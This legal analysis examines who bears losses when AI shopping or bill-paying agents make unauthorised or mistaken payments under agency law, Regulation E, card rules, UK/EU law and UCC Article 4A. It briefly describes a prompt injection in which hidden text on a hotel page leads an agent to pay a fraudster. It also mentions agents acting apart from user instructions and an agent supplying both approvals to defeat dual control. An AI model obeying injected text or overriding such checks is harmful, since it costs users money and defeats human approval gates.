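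Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". According to Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the tribunal reasoned that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that Air Canada was responsible for everything there, whether it came from a static page or a chatbot.

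The decision supports the tool view, but it is narrower than its fame suggests. The law firm Lerners explains that Moffatt won on negligent misrepresentation. The tribunal found that the airline owed a duty of care and had negligently made an untrue statement through its chatbot, and that Moffatt had relied on the statement and lost money. It did not have to find that the chatbot had made a contract for the airline. Business Law Today puts the damages at about C$650 and notes that the tribunal is not a court.

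Binding a company to purchases its agent makes on someone else's website goes further than the Air Canada case. Air Canada had invited customers to consult its chatbot, but a supplier that receives an order from an unfamiliar agent may have heard nothing from the company the agent is buying for.

Since January 2026, a California statute, AB 316, has ruled out one version of the airline's argument. A defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue in its defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The claimant must still prove the rest of the case, including why this defendant is the right one to sue.

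### Borrowing the rules of agency

Agency law already has rules for representatives who exceed their instructions. It also takes account of what the outsider reasonably believed, which a rule that treats the program simply as a tool does not. This is the best argument for applying agency law by analogy, even if a program cannot legally be an agent.

Actual authority is the power to act that a principal has given an agent. It can be express, as when a user types a command or switches on a permission, or implied from the task or past dealings. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit suggests that a user who repeatedly lets an agent perform a type of task may have given it implied authority to continue.

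*AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) illustrates the limits of authority with a human agent who has up to $100 to get a document delivered by 10 a.m. A courier charges $95 and the postal service $75. Choosing the courier is probably within the agent's authority, because the agent could reasonably prefer the more reliable service. Spending $150 would probably exceed that authority, and the agent might have to pay the extra $50.

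The same test is awkward to apply to software. Riedl and Desai mention a shopping bot that paid $31.43 for a dozen eggs, including taxes and fees. An instruction to buy eggs might implicitly limit the agent to the best price. But a bird flu outbreak could make eggs unusually expensive, and a human shopper might not know whether to pay or go without. A judge would normally ask what the agent reasonably understood the principal to want. For an AI agent, the closest substitute is to ask what a reasonable person would have understood from the same instructions and messages.

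Apparent authority protects an outsider who reasonably believes, because of something the principal said or did, that an agent has authority. A company might tell a supplier to take orders from its purchasing agent, or pay several of the agent's orders without complaint. The supplier can then rely on the agent's next order even if it exceeds a spending limit the company set privately, unless the supplier knows about the limit.

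An agent's own assurance that it has authority is not enough to bind its principal. Stern and Greenwood, in *From Fine Print to Machine Code*, give the example of a bar manager who tells a drinks distributor that she is authorised to buy new products. Under the Restatement's definition, her statement alone should not bind the bar. The bar's liability depends instead on the owner having made her the manager, a job in which people commonly order drinks. English law is similar. In *Armagas v Mundogas* (1986), the House of Lords refused to let an employee create authority by claiming to have it. Likewise, an AI agent's message that it can spend $40,000 should not by itself bind its principal.

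Ratification is approval after the event. A principal who knowingly accepts the benefit of an unauthorised act can become bound by it. If the distributor's manager sells unwanted stock after discovering that the agent ordered it, the distributor will have to pay the supplier. Because ratification requires knowledge, payment of the invoice is poor evidence that the distributor approved the purchase if the agent both ordered the stock and paid for it, and no employee saw either step.

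Frankfurt Kurnit considers the law unsettled on when an agent making consumer purchases binds its user. It expects the answer to depend on the authority the consumer gave, what the set-up led the merchant to believe, and what confirmations the agent's process included. Anthropic has told investors that it is unclear when an agent's act binds its user.

A related case concerns the merchant's permission instead of the customer's. In March 2026, a federal court in California granted Amazon a preliminary injunction against Comet, a shopping agent from the AI company Perplexity. Comet logged into customers' Amazon accounts at their direction. The judge thought Amazon would probably show that Comet had the customers' permission but not Amazon's. Frankfurt Kurnit reports that the case is before the Ninth Circuit. It is about computer-access law and does not determine whether a completed purchase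 binds the customer.

The main objection to the agency approach is that software lacks the features on which agency law depends. A human agent agrees to act for the principal and can be sued for exceeding instructions. A program does not agree to act and cannot be sued, so there is no agent to pay for the resulting loss. In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2026) therefore oppose applying agency law directly. They would use it to identify problems and then restrict AI agents technically, for example through the interfaces that connect them to other systems.

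That is sensible advice for designers, but it does not help a judge decide a case after a loss. A judge could treat the software as a tool and still ask what the deployer led the other party to believe. This would protect a supplier that relied on the deployer's conduct, but not one that knew the agent had exceeded its authority.

### The provider as the customer's agent

The third theory avoids the problem of giving software legal status, because companies can be agents. Stern and Greenwood argue that a company operating a shopping agent for customers may be those customers' legal agent. It would then have to follow their instructions and would owe them fiduciary duties, which require it to act loyally in their interests.

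The best reason to take this theory seriously is that a provider treated as the user's agent would owe the user a duty of loyalty. Riedl and Desai imagine a user who wants an item for less than $500. The AI agent finds it for $425 and $450, and buys the more expensive one because its provider has a deal with the seller. The user's instructions don't forbid this, but a human agent who did it would have breached the duty of loyalty.

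It is difficult to prove that the relationship exists. The customer and the provider must each show consent to it, and the provider must act on the customer's behalf and under the customer's control. A provider that operates the agent and makes purchases for customers could plausibly meet this test, but a developer that only licenses a model to a business is much less likely to. Stern and Greenwood have seen terms of service that expressly create an agency relationship, and suggest that other providers may prefer to be independent contractors. Calling themselves independent contractors may not protect them, because estate agents and lawyers often are too and still owe their clients fiduciary duties.

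*Mobley v Workday* gives some support for treating an AI supplier as its customer's agent. Workday supplied employers with AI tools for screening job applicants, and in July 2024 a federal court in California let discrimination claims proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. The court did not decide whether Workday was liable, and the claims arose under anti-discrimination statutes that expressly cover an employer's agents. The ruling is therefore weak authority for a dispute over a payment.

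### Applying the theories to the distributor

On the tool view, all twelve payment requests were the distributor's acts. After reading false invoices, the distributor's own software used the bank credential to do the job it was installed to do. The case would be different if the fraudster had copied the credential and sent the requests from another computer, because the distributor would then have used no tool.

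Agency rules produce a less uniform result. A human bookkeeper with the same instructions could reasonably have paid Friday's first invoice, since it bore what looked like a genuine approval. By Saturday night, $40,000 demands had been arriving every four hours, and at some point a reasonable person would have called a manager before paying again. The distributor could therefore argue that the agent had actual authority for the early payments but not for the later ones.

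The bank would reply that the payments were made with apparent authority. The distributor had arranged a credential that allowed $250,000 per payment, and the bank probably knew nothing of the $25,000 threshold. This argument would be weaker if the pattern of payments should have made the bank suspicious. The fraudster knew that the approvals were false and so could not rely on apparent authority.

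Ratification is unlikely to matter on these facts, because the distributor received nothing for its money and nobody there knew about the payments until Monday. If a manager had read the alert on Saturday and let the agent carry on, the bank could argue that the distributor had consented to the nine payments that followed.

The third theory depends on what the integrator does. If it only installed the AI agent and the distributor now runs it, the integrator is probably not the distributor's legal agent. If the integrator operates the AI agent as a bill-paying service, the distributor can argue that the integrator was its legal agent, disregarded the approval threshold, and should repay the $480,000. The integrator would answer that the invoices were marked as approved, so it followed its instructions as any reasonable agent would have understood them. That answer would be more convincing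 for Friday's payments than for Sunday's.

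## Losses on consumer accounts and cards

The most generous rules in payment law protect only consumers, so the distributor cannot use them. Suppose instead that a traveller tells an AI agent to book a hotel room for up to $500, and the agent pays $3,000 from her personal bank account for a non-refundable suite in the wrong city. She finds out after the dates have passed and asks her bank for a refund.

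In the United States, the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 and its detailed rules, Regulation E, govern consumers' claims over electronic payments from accounts held mainly for personal, family or household purposes. These payments include debit card payments and transfers through payment apps.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, states in its *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs* that a bank must investigate promptly once a customer reports an error and cannot make her contact the merchant first. The CFPB has also faulted an institution that summarily rejected claims from customers who had previously dealt with the same merchant. A bank would make a similar mistake if it rejected the traveller's claim merely because her agent had booked hotels before.

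### What counts as unauthorised

A transfer is unauthorised under Regulation E if it meets three conditions:

- A person other than the consumer initiated it.
- That person had no actual authority to initiate it.
- The consumer received no benefit from it.

Many complaints about shopping agents fail on the last condition. The traveller would have received a benefit if she had slept in the suite, even if she would never have chosen to pay $3,000 for it.

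An exception that matters a great deal for AI agents applies when a consumer furnishes an access device to someone else. That person's transfers do not count as unauthorised until the consumer notifies the bank that they are no longer allowed. An access device is a card, code or other means of starting electronic transfers from the consumer's account, including a username and password. The official commentary on Regulation E gives the examples of a family member and a co-worker. If the traveller lends her brother her debit card and PIN to withdraw $50, and he withdraws $400, she bears the whole $400.

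The exception exists because the bank doesn't know about the $50 limit. The traveller chose to trust her brother, and the cash machine received a valid card and PIN. The Consumer Bankers Association expects the same reasoning to apply to AI agents and warns that consumers may be liable for their agents' mistakes. The association's members benefit from this interpretation, but it follows from the text of the regulation.

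Notifying the bank ends the exception, but only for later transfers. Disconnecting the agent in its own app or complaining to the company that runs it does not count as notice, and the customer should keep proof that she contacted the bank. Under Regulation E, a customer can report a lost card in person, by phone or in writing, and written notice takes effect when she mails it. A court would probably treat a report about an agent the same way.

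A customer who notifies her bank that she has withdrawn an agent's permission should also change her password. *Scoop* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report based on interviews with bank executives and other industry sources, found that many banks cannot tell whether the user directed an agent's activity. After notice, that is mostly the bank's problem, because it bears the burden of proof. But a customer who gives notice and then lets the agent carry on booking hotels will find it hard to argue that she had withdrawn permission.

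### Is the agent a "person"?

Regulation E defines a person as a human being or an organisation. Software is neither, so the traveller might argue that the exception does not apply to her, because she furnished her login to a program. But a transfer is unauthorised only if a person other than the consumer initiated it. If the program is not a person, the bank can argue that the traveller made the payment herself with a faulty tool.

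The consumer has a stronger argument if she treats the company behind the agent, which is an organisation, as the relevant person. If the company runs the agent on its own servers and logs in with her password, it arguably initiated a $3,000 payment without actual authority. But she also gave the company that password, so the exception applies again.

The consumer can win only if the company initiated the payment and she never furnished it with an access device. Some agents might meet this test because they control a browser on the user's own computer and the password never leaves it. The bank would answer that she still gave the company the use of her password, which is much the same as lending it a card. The word "furnish" does not obviously require handing over a copy, and most judges would probably agree with the bank.

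The traveller has a better case if the bank issues an access token directly to the agent's provider after she approves the connection. An access device must be something that the *consumer* can use to initiate transfers, and she cannot use the provider's token, so on that reading she furnished no access device. The bank could still argue that by approving the connection she gave the provider actual authority to make any payment the token allowed. The wording on the approval screen would therefore be important evidence. "View your accounts and make payments" would help the bank much more than "book hotels within your budget".

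Some agent companies may also owe duties to the traveller. Regulation E applies to any company that holds a consumer's account, or that issues an access device and agrees to provide electronic transfers. The CFPB gives the example of a payment app whose mobile wallet makes debit card payments from the user's bank account. An agent company that offers a similar wallet would have to investigate errors and observe the limits on consumer liability.

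### When a fraudster hijacks the agent

The CFPB treats a payment as unauthorised if a hacker makes it using account details stolen from someone the consumer shared them with, such as a merchant, lender or employer. The same should apply if a hacker steals the traveller's password from the agent's provider, because she did not give the hacker her password. A consumer also does not furnish an access device if a fraudster tricks her into revealing her password, for example through a fake agent app.

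Liability is harder to assign in a prompt injection, because the fraudster never has the password. Suppose a fraudster hides text on a hotel's web page, and the traveller's agent reads it and sends the fraudster $3,000. The bank would say that the agent's provider initiated the transfer with a password the traveller had furnished, and that it doesn't matter whether the agent was deceived. If the traveller had lent her brother her card and a con artist had talked him into a payment, she would probably bear the loss. The traveller would reply that the fraudster initiated the transfer through the agent, just as a hacker might use somebody else's computer.

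Her argument is strongest if the hidden text gave the agent a new task, such as emptying her account. It is weaker if the agent was doing its ordinary job and paid for a room in a hotel that did not exist. That resembles a scam in which the customer makes the payment herself, and Regulation E generally does not treat such a payment as unauthorised. The CFPB's examples do not cover either case. If the court accepts that a hijacking would make the payment unauthorised, the bank should lose when nobody can establish whether the agent was hijacked or merely misled, because the bank has the burden of proof.

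### The caps, and why carelessness does not raise them

If a transfer is unauthorised, the consumer's maximum loss depends mainly on when she tells the bank. Benton (2025), in *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act*, sets out the tiers for a lost or stolen access device:

| When the consumer notifies the bank | Her maximum loss |
|---|---|
| Within two business days of learning of the loss or theft | $50, or the amount taken before notice if that is less |
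| Later, but within 60 days after the bank sends the statement showing the first unauthorised transfer | $500 |
| After those 60 days | Up to $500 for transfers within the period, plus every later transfer until she gives notice |

The bank can charge the consumer for the extra losses in the last two rows only if it proves that prompt notice would have prevented them. Her liability therefore depends on the timing of the transfers as well as their total. In one of Benton's examples, a consumer learns on Monday that a thief has taken her debit card. The thief spends $100 on Tuesday and $600 on Thursday, and she calls the bank on Friday. She can lose $50 of Tuesday's spending and $450 of Thursday's, for a total of $500. If the thief had spent $600 on Tuesday and $100 on Thursday, she would lose only $150, because most of the money was spent before her two days were up.

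The unlimited tier can apply to only part of a consumer's losses. In Benton's example, a bank sends a consumer a statement on 30 January showing $700 of unauthorised transfers. She ignores it, another $400 is taken on 10 April, and she reports everything the next day. She loses $500 of the first $700 and all of the later $400.

A consumer owes nothing for unauthorised transfers made without an access device until the 60-day reporting period has passed. A summary that bank examiners use describes these as transfers "not involving loss or theft" of a device. If that wording is right, the victim of a prompt injection may owe nothing, because the fraudster made the agent misuse a password without stealing it.

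A bank cannot increase these amounts by showing that the consumer was careless. Under the commentary on Regulation E, a consumer who writes her PIN on her debit card is no more liable for a thief's withdrawals than if she had memorised the number. But if she tells her brother the PIN and lends him the card, she is liable for whatever he takes, even if she chose him carefully and clearly explained the limit. So to hold the traveller liable for more, the bank must prove that she furnished the device or gave notice too late. Proving that she chose a badly reviewed agent or failed to set a spending limit does not increase her liability.

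Monitoring still matters because of the reporting deadlines. The 60 days run from when the bank sends the statement, whether or not the customer reads it, and a person who has delegated her bills to an agent may stop reading statements. If a fraudster uses a stolen login to take $200 a month, a customer who checks her first statement can stop the theft after a small loss, while one who first looks after six months may have no protection for payments taken after the 60 days. Banks must extend the deadlines for a reasonable period in extenuating circumstances, such as a hospital stay or a long trip, but relying on an agent to read the statements is unlikely to qualify.

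Regulation E also treats a bank as having notice, even without a report from the customer, once it knows of circumstances that reasonably suggest an unauthorised transfer has happened or may happen. Mills reports that banks have detected AI agents inside customers' accounts, some attempting actions that appeared independent of the user's instructions. If a bank saw that and did nothing, it would struggle to blame the customer for reporting late. However, its suspicions would probably not end the exception for furnished devices, because only notice from the consumer can do that.

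### The $3,000 hotel booking

The result in the traveller's case depends almost entirely on who initiated the payment and how they got access.

| Reading of the facts | Is the transfer unauthorised? | Her loss |
|---|---|---|
| The agent was her tool, so she made the payment herself | No | $3,000 |
| The provider made the payment with a password she had furnished | No, because of the exception | $3,000 |
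| The provider made it without authority, and she had furnished no access device | Yes | $0 to $50 |
| A hacker stole her password from the provider and made the payment | Yes | Up to $50 |
| She had told the bank before the payment that the agent was no longer authorised | Yes, if the provider made it and her permission had really ended | $0 |

The $500 tier does not apply because the only payment went out before she knew anything was wrong, so a late report could not have caused any of the loss. If a hacker had made a second $3,000 payment a week after she learned of the theft, and she still had not told the bank, her loss could rise to $500.

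The rows differ greatly, although the traveller's instruction is the same in all of them. If the transfer is authorised, her $500 limit does not reduce her loss. If it is unauthorised, she probably does not have to pay even the first $500, because the regulation applies to the whole transfer and she never agreed to any payment for that suite.

When an agent simply overspends, the first two readings are the most natural. Under both, her bank does not have to refund any of the loss, so she would have to recover it from the hotel or the agent's provider.

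### Credit cards and apparent authority

A credit card might not protect the traveller any better. Under the Truth in Lending Act, a cardholder owes at most $50 for unauthorised use, and nothing for such use after she notifies the card issuer. But the Act defines unauthorised use differently. The user must have had no actual, implied *or apparent* authority, and the cardholder must have received no benefit. She can therefore be liable for the whole charge if an outsider reasonably believed she had allowed it.

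*Martin v. American Express* (1978) is close to her case. Martin lent his card to a business associate and said he could charge up to $500. Martin testified that he had also written to American Express asking it not to let the account exceed $1,000. The bill came to about $5,300. Alabama's Court of Civil Appeals held that the $50 limit on liability for unauthorised use did not protect him, because a person who voluntarily lets someone use his card has authorised the use, even if that person exceeds a privately agreed spending limit.

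In *Towers World Airways v. PHH Aviation Systems* (1991), a company let the chief pilot of its leased jet use its credit card for the jet's fuel but forbade him to charge fuel for charter flights. He charged about $89,000 of charter fuel anyway. The federal appeals court in New York held the company liable because fuel sellers would reasonably assume that a chief pilot carrying the aircraft's card could buy fuel for the aircraft.

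These cases suggest that an agent with a stored credit card can bind its user well beyond $500. *Martin* is the easier one to apply. Apparent authority depends on what the hotel believed, and if the agent entered the traveller's name and card number, the hotel may have thought it was dealing with the traveller herself. A judge could avoid that question by holding, as in *Martin*, that she took the risk when she handed over the card. But if the hotel received a signed mandate showing a $500 ceiling, it could not reasonably believe that the agent had authority to spend $3,000.

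Notifying the issuer can be less effective for a credit card than for a debit card. In *Walker Bank v. Jones* (1983), a woman told her bank that she would no longer honour her husband's credit card charges. Utah's Supreme Court nevertheless held her liable for his later charges because he still had a card in his name and shops had no reason to doubt that he could use it. Someone with a misbehaving agent should therefore get the card number cancelled, not just tell the issuer that the agent has lost its permission.

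Credit cards have an advantage when the merchant is at fault, because the cardholder can dispute a charge for goods or services that weren't delivered as agreed, whoever placed the order. That would help the traveller if the hotel had closed, but the hotel offered what her agent booked.

Card networks such as Visa and Mastercard generally promise cardholders zero liability for unauthorised transactions on debit and credit cards, which covers the $50 or $500 that the statutes would otherwise leave with the customer. Benton notes that if a bank's account agreement incorporates the network's limits, the bank cannot charge the customer more than those limits allow. The promise does not cover authorised payments, so it is of little use to someone who gave an agent her card and regrets what it bought. Network rules may also require reasonable care, but a careless customer who loses the network's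 protection still has the statutory caps.

The Consumer Bankers Association also raises the concern that an agent may choose how to pay. Card networks fund their protections partly through fees on merchants, and some crypto and AI companies are building cheaper ways to pay outside those networks. An agent looking for the lowest price might use one of them to save its user a few dollars. The user may learn only after a loss that the payment had fewer protections or that the federal rules did not cover it. Banks have an interest in making this point because they earn money from cards, but it still matters to consumers.

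### What the banks have done

In October 2026, large US banks began to bar outside agents from moving money. *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) reports that Citi does not let third-party agents log in to customers' accounts or make transactions, though customers can still give certain providers read-only access. Bank of America said it would limit agents until it had worked out who is ultimately liable for the payments they authorise. It also said a person should approve money leaving an account. JPMorgan Chase said it would block agents from client accounts.

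PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026) reports that banks commonly let agents see accounts but not move money on their own. A bank can enforce this only if it can recognise an agent that logs in as the customer. Banks want to keep deposits as well as protect customers. According to Albu, they have told regulators that agents could move customers' idle deposits into products that pay more interest.

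Wells Fargo has also changed its terms, effective 24 November. According to the bank's summary, *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026), requests through a third-party AI tool "may be treated as if they came directly from you", and the bank can block particular tools. Faisal (2026), in *Wells Fargo's New Rule*, quotes stronger wording from the agreement itself, under which an agent's transactions are "deemed to have been initiated and authorized directly by you". The agreement also makes customers solely responsible for monitoring their agents. Faisal puts the number of the bank's digital customers at about 70 million.

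JPMorgan, Citi and Bank of America have also warned customers that they could be liable (Hindustan Times, 2026). Colliander (2026) notes in *Bankerna* that several of the largest US banks have tightened their terms while building their own AI assistants.

### Can a bank's terms change the result?

The Electronic Fund Transfer Act bars any agreement that waives a consumer's rights under it. Under Regulation E's commentary, an agreement cannot make a consumer liable for more of an unauthorised transfer than the regulation allows. The effect of the Wells Fargo terms therefore depends on these rules and on the kind of loss.

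If a customer gives an agent her password and it overspends, bank terms that "deem" the transfer authorised add little, because the exception for furnished devices already leaves the loss with her. If a hacker steals the password from the agent's provider, the terms should not help the bank, because the transfer is unauthorised under the regulation and an agreement with the customer cannot change that. Otherwise, banks could also deem transfers made with stolen debit cards authorised and avoid the caps on customers' liability.

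The monitoring clause is similarly limited. A bank can sensibly tell customers to watch their agents, but a customer's failure to do so cannot raise the customer's liability caps.

The bank's best argument is that its terms do not waive anything. The CFPB accepts that a consumer can give a third party actual authority, and the bank might say that customers do this when they accept the agreement. A judge should be sceptical, because continuing to use online banking is poor evidence that a customer gave an agent unlimited authority to spend her money. Wells Fargo told its customers that they did not need to take any action, and that the new terms would apply if they kept using the service. The traveller's instruction to her agent to spend no more than $500 is direct evidence of the authority she gave.

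Customers and banks could also disagree about when a revocation takes effect. The version of Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement* (2026) that took effect in May covered delegates, the people a customer appoints to use an account. It treated their transactions as authorised, "including those you did not want or intend", until the customer had revoked their permission and the bank had had a reasonable opportunity to act. Regulation E's exception ends when the consumer notifies the bank, and it doesn't mention any extra time. If the bank applied the same approach to an AI agent, a customer who called at 10:00 to revoke the agent's permission could still use Regulation E to dispute a payment it made at 10:20, even if the bank was still processing her request. The May agreement allowed for such conflicts by applying its rule "unless otherwise provided by law or regulation".

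Regulators have started to take an interest in banks' policies on AI agents, as PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks' Agentic AI Policies* (2026) reported on 7 December. A day later, its *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026) reported that the state was examining whether major banks were unfairly shifting losses to customers. Asking whether a term is unfair is useful even if a court would not enforce it, because a customer who reads that she is responsible for everything her agent does may never report a hacked payment and so miss the 60-day deadline. Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* reports that financial services lawyers expect litigation and think agents will test consumer protection law.

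### The UK and the EU

Under the UK's Payment Services Regulations 2017, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it in the form she agreed with her bank. The regulations have no direct equivalent of the American exception for furnished devices, so a British traveller who allowed her agent to spend £500 could more easily argue that she never consented to a £3,000 payment. Her bank would reply that she had agreed to treat any instruction given with her credentials as consent, but proof that the agent used them would not necessarily establish that she consented.

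Many online payments in the UK also require strong customer authentication, which usually means approving the payment on a phone. This can work as an approval gate. If the screen showed the hotel's name and £3,000 and the traveller tapped "approve", she will struggle to deny consent. She has a much better case if the agent completed the check by itself.

A bank must normally refund a customer for an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. The customer can lose up to £35 if somebody used a lost, stolen or misappropriated payment instrument. The customer must report the payment without undue delay, and no later than 13 months after it was made.

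Carelessness matters more in Britain than in the United States. A British customer can be liable for the whole loss if she was grossly negligent in protecting her credentials. Gross negligence is much worse than an ordinary mistake, but a bank might allege it against someone who pasted her banking password into an unknown agent after repeated warnings. Unless the customer acted fraudulently, however, she owes nothing for payments made after she notified the bank, for most unauthorised online purchases, or for payments where the bank failed to apply the strong authentication the rules required.

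The Consumer Credit Act 1974 partly governs credit cards. It protects a cardholder from liability when another person uses the card, unless that person was acting as the cardholder's agent or the law treats them as if they were. Whether it covers a purchase by an AI agent depends on the unsettled question of whose act the purchase was.

Since October 2024, UK payment firms have also had to reimburse many victims of authorised push payment fraud, in which a fraudster deceives someone into sending money by bank transfer. The scheme covers up to £85,000 per claim. A customer whose agent pays a fake hotel may be able to recover the money even if the payment was authorised. However, the rules were written for cases where the fraudster deceives the customer, and may not cover cases where the fraudster deceives her software.

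The EU's second Payment Services Directive, on which the UK regulations are based, has a similar structure and a cap of €50. In November 2025 the European Parliament and the Council of the EU provisionally agreed on a Payment Services Regulation to replace much of the directive, which remains in force until the new rules apply. The regulation would make payment firms cover customers' losses if they failed to put proper fraud prevention in place, and refund victims of fraudsters who impersonate the customer's own payment firm. A customer whose agent was fooled by a fake bank message could try to use the impersonation rule, but she would face the same question of who was deceived. Neither change would help a traveller whose agent booked a real hotel for six times her budget.

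## Losses on business accounts

In the United States, the main source of law for business accounts such as the distributor's is Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model statute on bank transfers that every state has enacted with small variations. Article 4A also covers some individuals. Gygi's *EFTA Coverage of Modern Consumer Wire Transfers* explains that wire transfers have traditionally fallen outside the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, so a consumer whose agent sends one may lose that Act's caps on liability.

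### How Article 4A allocates a loss

The bank starts with the loss. It must refund an unauthorised payment, with interest, unless it can shift the loss to its customer. A court decides this by asking four questions in order:

1. Did the customer authorise the payment order, or does agency law bind the customer to it? If so, the customer bears the loss and the court can stop there.
2. If not, had the bank and the customer agreed on a commercially reasonable security procedure? This is a method of verifying that an order is the customer's, such as a password combined with a code from a separate device.
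3. Did the bank accept the order in good faith, and follow both the procedure and any instruction from the customer restricting which orders it could accept? If the bank proves this, the order counts as the customer's even though nobody authorised it.
4. Can the customer prove that the breach came from outside? The loss returns to the bank if the order was not the work, even indirectly, of somebody the customer had entrusted with payment duties, or of somebody who got into the customer's payment systems or obtained a password or similar information from a source the customer controlled.

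Section 4A-202 contains the first three tests and section 4A-203 the fourth, while section 4A-204 requires the refund.

A judge decides whether a procedure was commercially reasonable. Under New York's version, *Authorized and Verified Payment Orders* (New York State Senate, 2025), the judge considers the customer's wishes, the usual size, type and frequency of its payments, the alternatives the bank offered, and what similar banks and customers use. The procedure does not have to be the best available. If a customer refuses a suitable procedure and expressly agrees to be bound by payments made under a weaker one, the judge must treat the weaker one as reasonable.

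The bank and customer generally cannot change these rules by contract. A term that treats every payment by an AI agent as authorised would therefore not excuse the bank from having a reasonable security procedure. A customer that fails to take ordinary care to spot an unauthorised payment and report it within a reasonable time, at most 90 days, loses the interest on its refund but not the refund itself. A separate provision bars objections to the payment after a year.

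### Why a valid credential usually leaves the loss with the customer

Article 4A's drafters were mainly worried about impostors. In *Choice Escrow and Land Title v. BancorpSouth Bank* (2014), Judge Wollman wrote that a bank rarely wins on the question of whether a payment was authorized, because a bank receiving an electronic message ordinarily cannot tell who sent it or whether the sender had authority.

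AI agents make that first question much easier for the bank. The distributor's own software sent the twelve orders, using a credential the distributor had arranged for it. If the court treats the agent as a tool, the distributor authorised the payments, which ends the case. If the court applies agency rules by analogy, the bank can still argue that the agent had apparent authority.

Even if the distributor persuades the court that its agent had no authority, the credential again helps the bank. The security procedure was meant to check that an order came from the distributor, and these orders did. The bank had probably never agreed to check whether the distributor owed the money.

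On the fourth question, the distributor could argue that software is not a "person" entrusted with payment duties, and that the fraudster only sent in invoices, without entering its payment systems or learning a password. That reading is reasonable, but the distributor has the burden of proof, and the bank would reply that the employee who gave the agent its credential had payment duties and indirectly helped to cause the transfers. According to Public.Law's *N.Y. Uniform Commercial Code Law Section 4-A-203*, a customer can lose on this question even if a thief obtained its information through no fault of the customer's. The drafters expected businesses to supervise their employees and guard access to their payment systems, and a court would probably expect them to supervise an agent in the same way.

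### When the bank's safeguards fall short

Patco, a small construction company in Maine, used online banking mainly for its weekly payroll, and had never made a payroll payment above $36,634.74. In May 2009, thieves who had an employee's password and the answers to her security questions made six withdrawals totalling $588,851. The bank blocked or recovered all but $345,444. The bank's software had given the withdrawals risk scores of up to 790 out of 1,000, compared with Patco's normal range of 10 to 214, but nobody at the bank was reviewing the scores.

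Chief Judge Lynch (2012), in *Patco Constr. Co., Inc. v. People's United Bank*, held that the bank's security procedure was commercially unreasonable. The bank had lowered the amount that triggered security questions from $100,000 to $1 for all customers, so Patco's staff typed in the answers for every payment, giving malicious software more chances to record them. The bank also applied no more checks to highly suspicious payments than to routine ones. Lynch emphasised that the ruling rested on the combination of these failures and the bank's lack of monitoring, not on any single one.

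The appeals court returned the case to the lower court without ordering the bank to pay or deciding what responsibilities Patco had under Article 4A. It also rejected Patco's negligence claim, because the Article already defines the care that a bank and its customer owe each other.

An AI agent that stores the answer to every security question will pass every check, just as the thieves did. When a payment looks unusual, a bank that knows an agent operates the account would do better to require a step that only a person can complete. The judge considers the customer's circumstances only as far as the bank knew them, so if the distributor never told the bank about its agent, it has little ground to complain that the procedure did not account for one.

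A bank can also lose in court after following a reasonable procedure. In January 2009, the controller of Experi-Metal, a Michigan manufacturer, typed his login details and security code into a fake bank website. Over about six and a half hours, a criminal used them to wire out $1.9 million, mostly to countries such as Russia and Estonia. The criminal funded the transfers by overdrawing an account that normally had a zero balance by $5 million.

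JPMorgan Chase warned Experi-Metal's bank, Comerica, at about 11:30. Comerica disabled the company's logins at 12:25, but the criminal was already logged in and sent another fifteen orders before the bank ended the session at 14:05. Comerica eventually recovered all but $561,399.

In *Experi-Metal Inc v. Comerica Bank*, Judge Duggan (2011) found that Comerica had followed a commercially reasonable procedure but ruled against the bank because it had not proved good faith. Good faith requires honesty and reasonable commercial standards of fair dealing, and Comerica had not offered adequate evidence of what those standards required in a phishing attack. Duggan was inclined to think that a bank dealing fairly would have stopped the payments sooner. Because the bank lost for lack of evidence, the case is weaker authority than its result suggests. Duggan was not persuaded that banks had to monitor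 business accounts for fraud in January 2009, but a bank would find it harder to argue today that it need not do so.

Experi-Metal's president said she had removed the controller's power to make wire transfers, but the judge found that one form she had signed covered only telephone requests and the other did not mention the online service. A business should therefore withdraw an agent's permission through the service the agent uses. The case also suggests that the business should ask the bank to end any open session, because an agent already logged in may be able to continue after its password stops working.

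### Customers that refuse a safeguard

Choice Escrow, a Missouri company that held money for people buying property, declined BancorpSouth's offers of a daily limit on the total it could wire and of dual control, under which a second employee with a separate login must approve each transfer. Choice signed a waiver, and when the bank recommended dual control again in 2009, a Choice director replied that an employee was often alone in the office. A few months later, a criminal used a virus to copy an employee's login and the characteristics of her computer, and wired $440,000 to Cyprus.

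Choice bore the whole loss. The court treated the safeguards Choice had refused as part of what the bank had offered, and found the package commercially reasonable. Dual control would not have been a great burden, because one employee could prepare a transfer in the morning and another could approve it in the afternoon. Wollman also rejected the idea that bank staff had to review every order. The agreed checks were automatic and left staff little discretion, so the court had less to examine when it considered good faith. The transfer's description, "invoice:equipment", was odd for a property escrow company, but not odd enough to require the bank to stop the transfer.

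A bank could use this reasoning if it offered businesses a separate login for AI agents, with a low cap and a requirement that a person approve anything above it. A customer that refused the offer in writing and gave its agent an ordinary login would probably bear the resulting losses. Its best argument would be that the safeguard did not suit its business. A company whose agent makes hundreds of small payments a day could reasonably object to approving each one, but the distributor would struggle to object to approving payments above $25,000, because it chose that threshold itself.

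A bank must actually offer a control to a customer before it can claim that the customer refused it. In *Patco*, the bank said customers could have turned on email alerts, while Patco said it had asked for alerts and nobody had told it they were available. The court did not resolve the dispute. A bank that puts its controls for agents in an obscure settings menu may struggle to prove that a customer refused them.

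Dual control also fails if the agent can provide both approvals. Choice's director said that dual control would be difficult unless the staff shared passwords, and a company might give its agent two logins for the same reason. The bank would then receive two valid approvals and could say it had followed the procedure. The current New York text and the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Authorized and Verified Payment Orders* refer to compliance with the *bank's* obligations, which suggests that a bank does not have to prove that the customer met its own.

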